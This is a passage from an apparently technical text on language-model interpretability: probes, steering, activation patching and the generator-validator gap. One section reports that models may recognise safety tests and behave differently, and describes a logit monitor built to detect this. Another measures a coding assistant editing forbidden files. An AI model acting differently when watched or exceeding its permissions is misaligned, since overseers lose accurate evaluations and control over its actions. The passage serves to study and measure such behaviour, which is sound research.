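| Readout fitted to each instruction | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.810 |

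Under the usual question, the margin scored only about 0.03 below the hidden-state readouts. The gap widened when the answer words had an unusual meaning. This supports using plain verdict words in the main measurement of an In-or-Out experiment. A drop in AUC under a negated question may reflect difficulty with the wording rather than a lack of information about the options.

The ordinary readout had access to the hidden state but also failed, though not always for the same models as the margin. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, negation left the AUC of the verdict margin at 0.853, but the ordinary readout fell to 0.174. The model had correctly reversed its answers, and the readout apparently depended in part on whether the model was about to say Yes. The isolated judgement scored 0.829. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, the margin fell to 0.432 and the isolated judgement remained at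 0.835.

Jang and colleagues also fitted the readout to the model's own yes/no verdicts instead of the gold labels. After removing the expression subspace, they applied the readout to states recorded under the negated question. It predicted the model's verdict on the usual question with a median AUC of 0.924, but its verdict on the negated question with a median of only 0.675. When the model contradicted itself, the AUC for the verdict on the usual question was 0.953. The state before a contradictory answer therefore still contained the verdict on the usual question.

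The wording affected the readout late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the ordinary readout had an AUC of about 0.78 whether the question was normal, was negated or used "No" to mean correct. Nine-tenths of the way through, the AUC was 0.813 for the normal question but 0.632 for the negated one.

"Judgement" may be too strong a word, however. A readout fitted to the state at the end of the proposed answer, before the model had been asked to judge anything, had an AUC of 0.741. Asking the question raised the AUC to 0.812. Much of the signal may therefore come from how the model processed the answer, such as how familiar it was, rather than from a decision about whether it was correct.

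### Why a successful probe does not show use

In the table of four files, when $a = 0$, a probe can read $p$ perfectly, but $p$ has no effect on the margin. Information that a probe can read is called *decodable*. Showing that the model uses this information requires evidence that changing it changes the model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary English sentences, made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three standard English tests better than the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens did. It also worked in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe had an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish, compared with 0.66 for log-probability, and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.58.

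Part of the difference is that sentence probability doesn't measure grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common error, and people may well write it more often than a correct sentence with an odd meaning. When Wang and colleagues used pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was more plausible, log-probability did better than the probe. The two scores were only weakly correlated. Before concluding that an output score has lost information that the probe found, the experimenter should check that both were meant to measure the same thing.

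Wang and colleagues also trained probes on small parts of the hidden states. A selected 0.01 per cent of the neurons, about ten, was enough for a useful probe, and randomly chosen neurons worked to some extent. Because so many parts of the network contain the information, a successful probe on one part is only weak evidence that the model relies on it.

A probe can also stay accurate when the model performs much worse. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect errors that the researchers had injected into models' reasoning, and compared two versions of Qwen3-4B. The version trained to think at length gave the right final answer to 1.2 per cent of the problems with injected errors, compared with 27.9 per cent for the ordinary version. The probes' AUCs differed by at most 0.004. Evidently, the model could fail to correct an error even when a probe could detect it from the hidden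 states.

Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence. Jang and colleagues added the ordinary readout direction to the hidden states three-quarters of the way through the network. They measured the amount added in standard deviations of the states along that direction.

| Answer format | Change in margin towards "correct", per unit | Change in share of "correct" verdicts, from −1 to +1 unit |
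|---|---|---|
| Yes means correct | 2.39 | 9.3 points |
| A means correct | 1.30 | 4.3 points |
| B means correct | 0.46 | 2.7 points |

Random directions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels, had almost no effect, so the readout direction does influence the verdict. But the researchers tested the ordinary readout, not the isolated judgement. About half of the squared length of the ordinary readout's final-layer direction lay in the expression subspace, and the effect was much weaker when B meant correct. Part of the effect may therefore have come from pushing the model towards particular answer words. Jang and colleagues say that separate interventions on judgement and expression are still needed.

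Laubrock used two other interventions to locate the effect of post-training. The first, *model stitching*, joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. In the two models for which he had versions from every training stage, he used it to trace the change in judgements about human and AI texts to the early layers. He also used activation patching to copy hidden states between versions. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the positions after the text transferred the change in the answers, but copying the states of the text itself did not. He could not have found this with a probe alone, because a probe doesn't alter the computation.

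### Judging an option and producing it

Behaviour raises a similar problem. A model may accept an answer when asked about it but rarely give that answer itself. Rodriguez and colleagues call the difference the *generator-validator gap*. Their validator score is the margin of Yes over No for a proposed answer. Their generator score is

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer's first token when the model has to complete a sentence or answer a question. Earlier work had mostly checked whether models accept the answers they generate. Comparing the scores also covers answers that the model seldom gives.

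Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on three tasks besides the category questions described earlier, where the correlation was 0.76. For judging whether one word could replace another in a sentence, the two scores had a correlation of 0.58 overall, but only 0.33 among acceptable replacements. The correlation was 0.19 among correct answers to trivia questions and 0.06 among correct last words of passages. A high margin for a correct answer therefore did not reliably predict how readily the model would produce it.

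RankAlign trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. It raised the correlation between the two to 0.94 on category questions. On trivia questions, it raised the correlation among correct answers from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64 to 40 per cent. A model's judgements can therefore get worse while becoming more consistent with the answers it generates.

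But a low correlation doesn't always mean the model is inconsistent. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked for an example is unlikely to name them equally often. The generator score depends on both how likely an answer is to be correct and how often people mention it.

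They derive a correction from an idealised model that never gives an answer it considers wrong. Let $p_V(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ is correct, and $g(y)$ the average probability of giving $y$ when the model considers it correct. Then the probability of generating $y$ is

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,g(y)$$

If the prompt asks for a wrong answer, the model can give $y$ only when it considers $y$ incorrect. With $g'(y)$ as the average probability of giving it in that case,

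$$p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\,g'(y)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot \frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

If the model is equally likely to mention $y$ in both cases, the last factor is 1. The validator's log-odds should then equal $\log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$.

Suppose a model assigns a 99 per cent probability to helium being a noble gas and the same to oganesson, and that $g$ and $g'$ are both 0.4 for helium and 0.001 for oganesson. The model would output "helium" with a probability of 0.396 when asked for a noble gas and 0.004 when asked for something that isn't one. For oganesson, the probabilities would be 0.00099 and 0.00001. The ratio is 99 in both cases, so the correction removes the difference in popularity.

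Real models don't meet these assumptions exactly, so the researchers tested two versions of the correction. One subtracts the answer's log-probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. The other subtracts the answer's log-probability when there is no question. The table shows how well the generator scores separated correct from incorrect responses to the same prompt, before any extra training.

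| Task | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, wrong-answer correction | AUC, no-question correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.575 | 0.645 | 0.810 |
| Writing Python code | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.669 | 0.812 | 0.777 |

Both corrections improved the AUC on all three tasks. The paper also states that both improved the correlation with the validator everywhere, but in its own figures the no-question correction lowered the correlation for Python code from 0.34 to 0.22.

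Training on the corrected scores raised the AUC further, to as much as 0.942 for Python code. But all these results come from ranking fixed sets of responses, and the researchers did not show that the training changed the answers the model produces with greedy decoding.

Similarly, if the coding assistant never edits tables.py, it may have misunderstood the permission, or the task may not have required a change to that file. The experimenter therefore has to compare edits to the same file, in the same task, with and without permission. If a task requires a change to charts.py, and the assistant makes it in 90 per cent of runs when the user permits the edit and in 30 per cent when the user forbids it, permission raises the edit rate by 60 percentage points.

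### Unspoken signs of evaluation awareness

Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If they behave differently as a result, a safety test can be misleading. Counting these statements is a simple way to detect *evaluation awareness*, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In 2026, researchers built a logit monitor that measures how likely the model is to make such a statement, whether or not it does.

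The monitor stops after each sentence in the model's reasoning and supplies the words "The user might be testing". It multiplies the probabilities of these tokens to get the probability that the model would write them next. A response's score is the highest of these probabilities. The researchers tested the monitor on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, using prompts from a safety test and from ordinary users' conversations.

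With one response per prompt, the monitor separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.79. Counting explicit statements gave an AUC of only 0.75, even with 100 responses per prompt. Before the model had written any reasoning, the monitor already had an AUC of 0.74, or 0.83 when it used another sentence, "This is clearly a test".

The score barely predicted whether a particular response would contain such a statement. Among responses to the safety test, the presence of a statement in the response explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in the score. Whether the prompt produced at least one such statement across 100 responses explained 24.9 per cent. The monitor therefore mainly measures a tendency that the prompt creates, and chance largely determines which responses express it.

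Prompts from a safety test differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so an AUC of 0.79 could partly reflect those differences. The scores also depend on which sentence is used. Scores for "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with scores for "This is clearly a test", but only at 0.08 with scores for "This is a fictional scenario".

An unspoken tendency may also affect behaviour less than a written statement does. In this safety test, sentences about being tested in Kimi K2.5's reasoning make it more likely to refuse requests. If the written sentence causes the refusal, two responses with the same monitor score could end differently because only one contains such a sentence.

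### Evidence that would link a readout to action

One way to test the coding assistant is to measure the margins with In-or-Out questions, give the assistant ordinary tasks in separate conversations, and check whether the margins predict which files it edits. A good prediction can be misleading, because the instruction affects both the margins and the edits. Suppose the assistant edits 90 of 100 permitted files and 10 of 100 forbidden ones, and every permitted file has a higher margin than every forbidden one. Even if the edits were unrelated to the margins within each group, the margins would predict the edits with an AUC of 0.90.

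The experimenter should therefore compare margins within each gold-label group. If the forbidden files that the assistant edits tend to have higher margins than those it leaves alone, the margin contains information about the assistant's actions beyond the gold label. The tasks have to give the assistant a reason to edit both forbidden and permitted files. The comparison should also control for how useful each edit would be, because the margin may predict edits only because files that seem relevant have higher margins and are edited more often.

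A threshold estimated from the questions may not carry over to actions, even if the ranking does, so the experimenter should estimate the threshold for edits from the edits themselves. In Dong and colleagues' terms for decisions to act, the assistant scores a hit when it makes an edit it should make and a false alarm when it makes one it should not. The hit rate and false-alarm rate together give the criterion.

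Only an intervention can show that the assistant's actions depend on the information that produces the margin. One test is to find the direction in the hidden states that separates permitted from forbidden files in the In-or-Out questions, then shift the hidden states along it while the assistant works on an ordinary task. If the task uses the same information, a shift towards In should make the assistant edit more forbidden files, and a shift towards Out should make it edit fewer permitted ones. A shift of the same size in a random direction should have little effect, and the quality of the code should stay about the same.

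Activation patching gives a more specific test. The experimenter runs the same task twice, once with charts.py permitted and once with it forbidden, and copies the hidden states at selected positions from the permitted run into the forbidden one. If the assistant then edits charts.py but still leaves the other forbidden files alone, those states contain information about whether charts.py is permitted, and the assistant uses that information when it acts.

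If the change affects the In-or-Out answers but not the edits, the direction may matter only for answering questions. If removing the direction leaves the edits unchanged, the assistant may not use that information when editing, or the information may also be present in another layer or direction that the experimenter did not alter.
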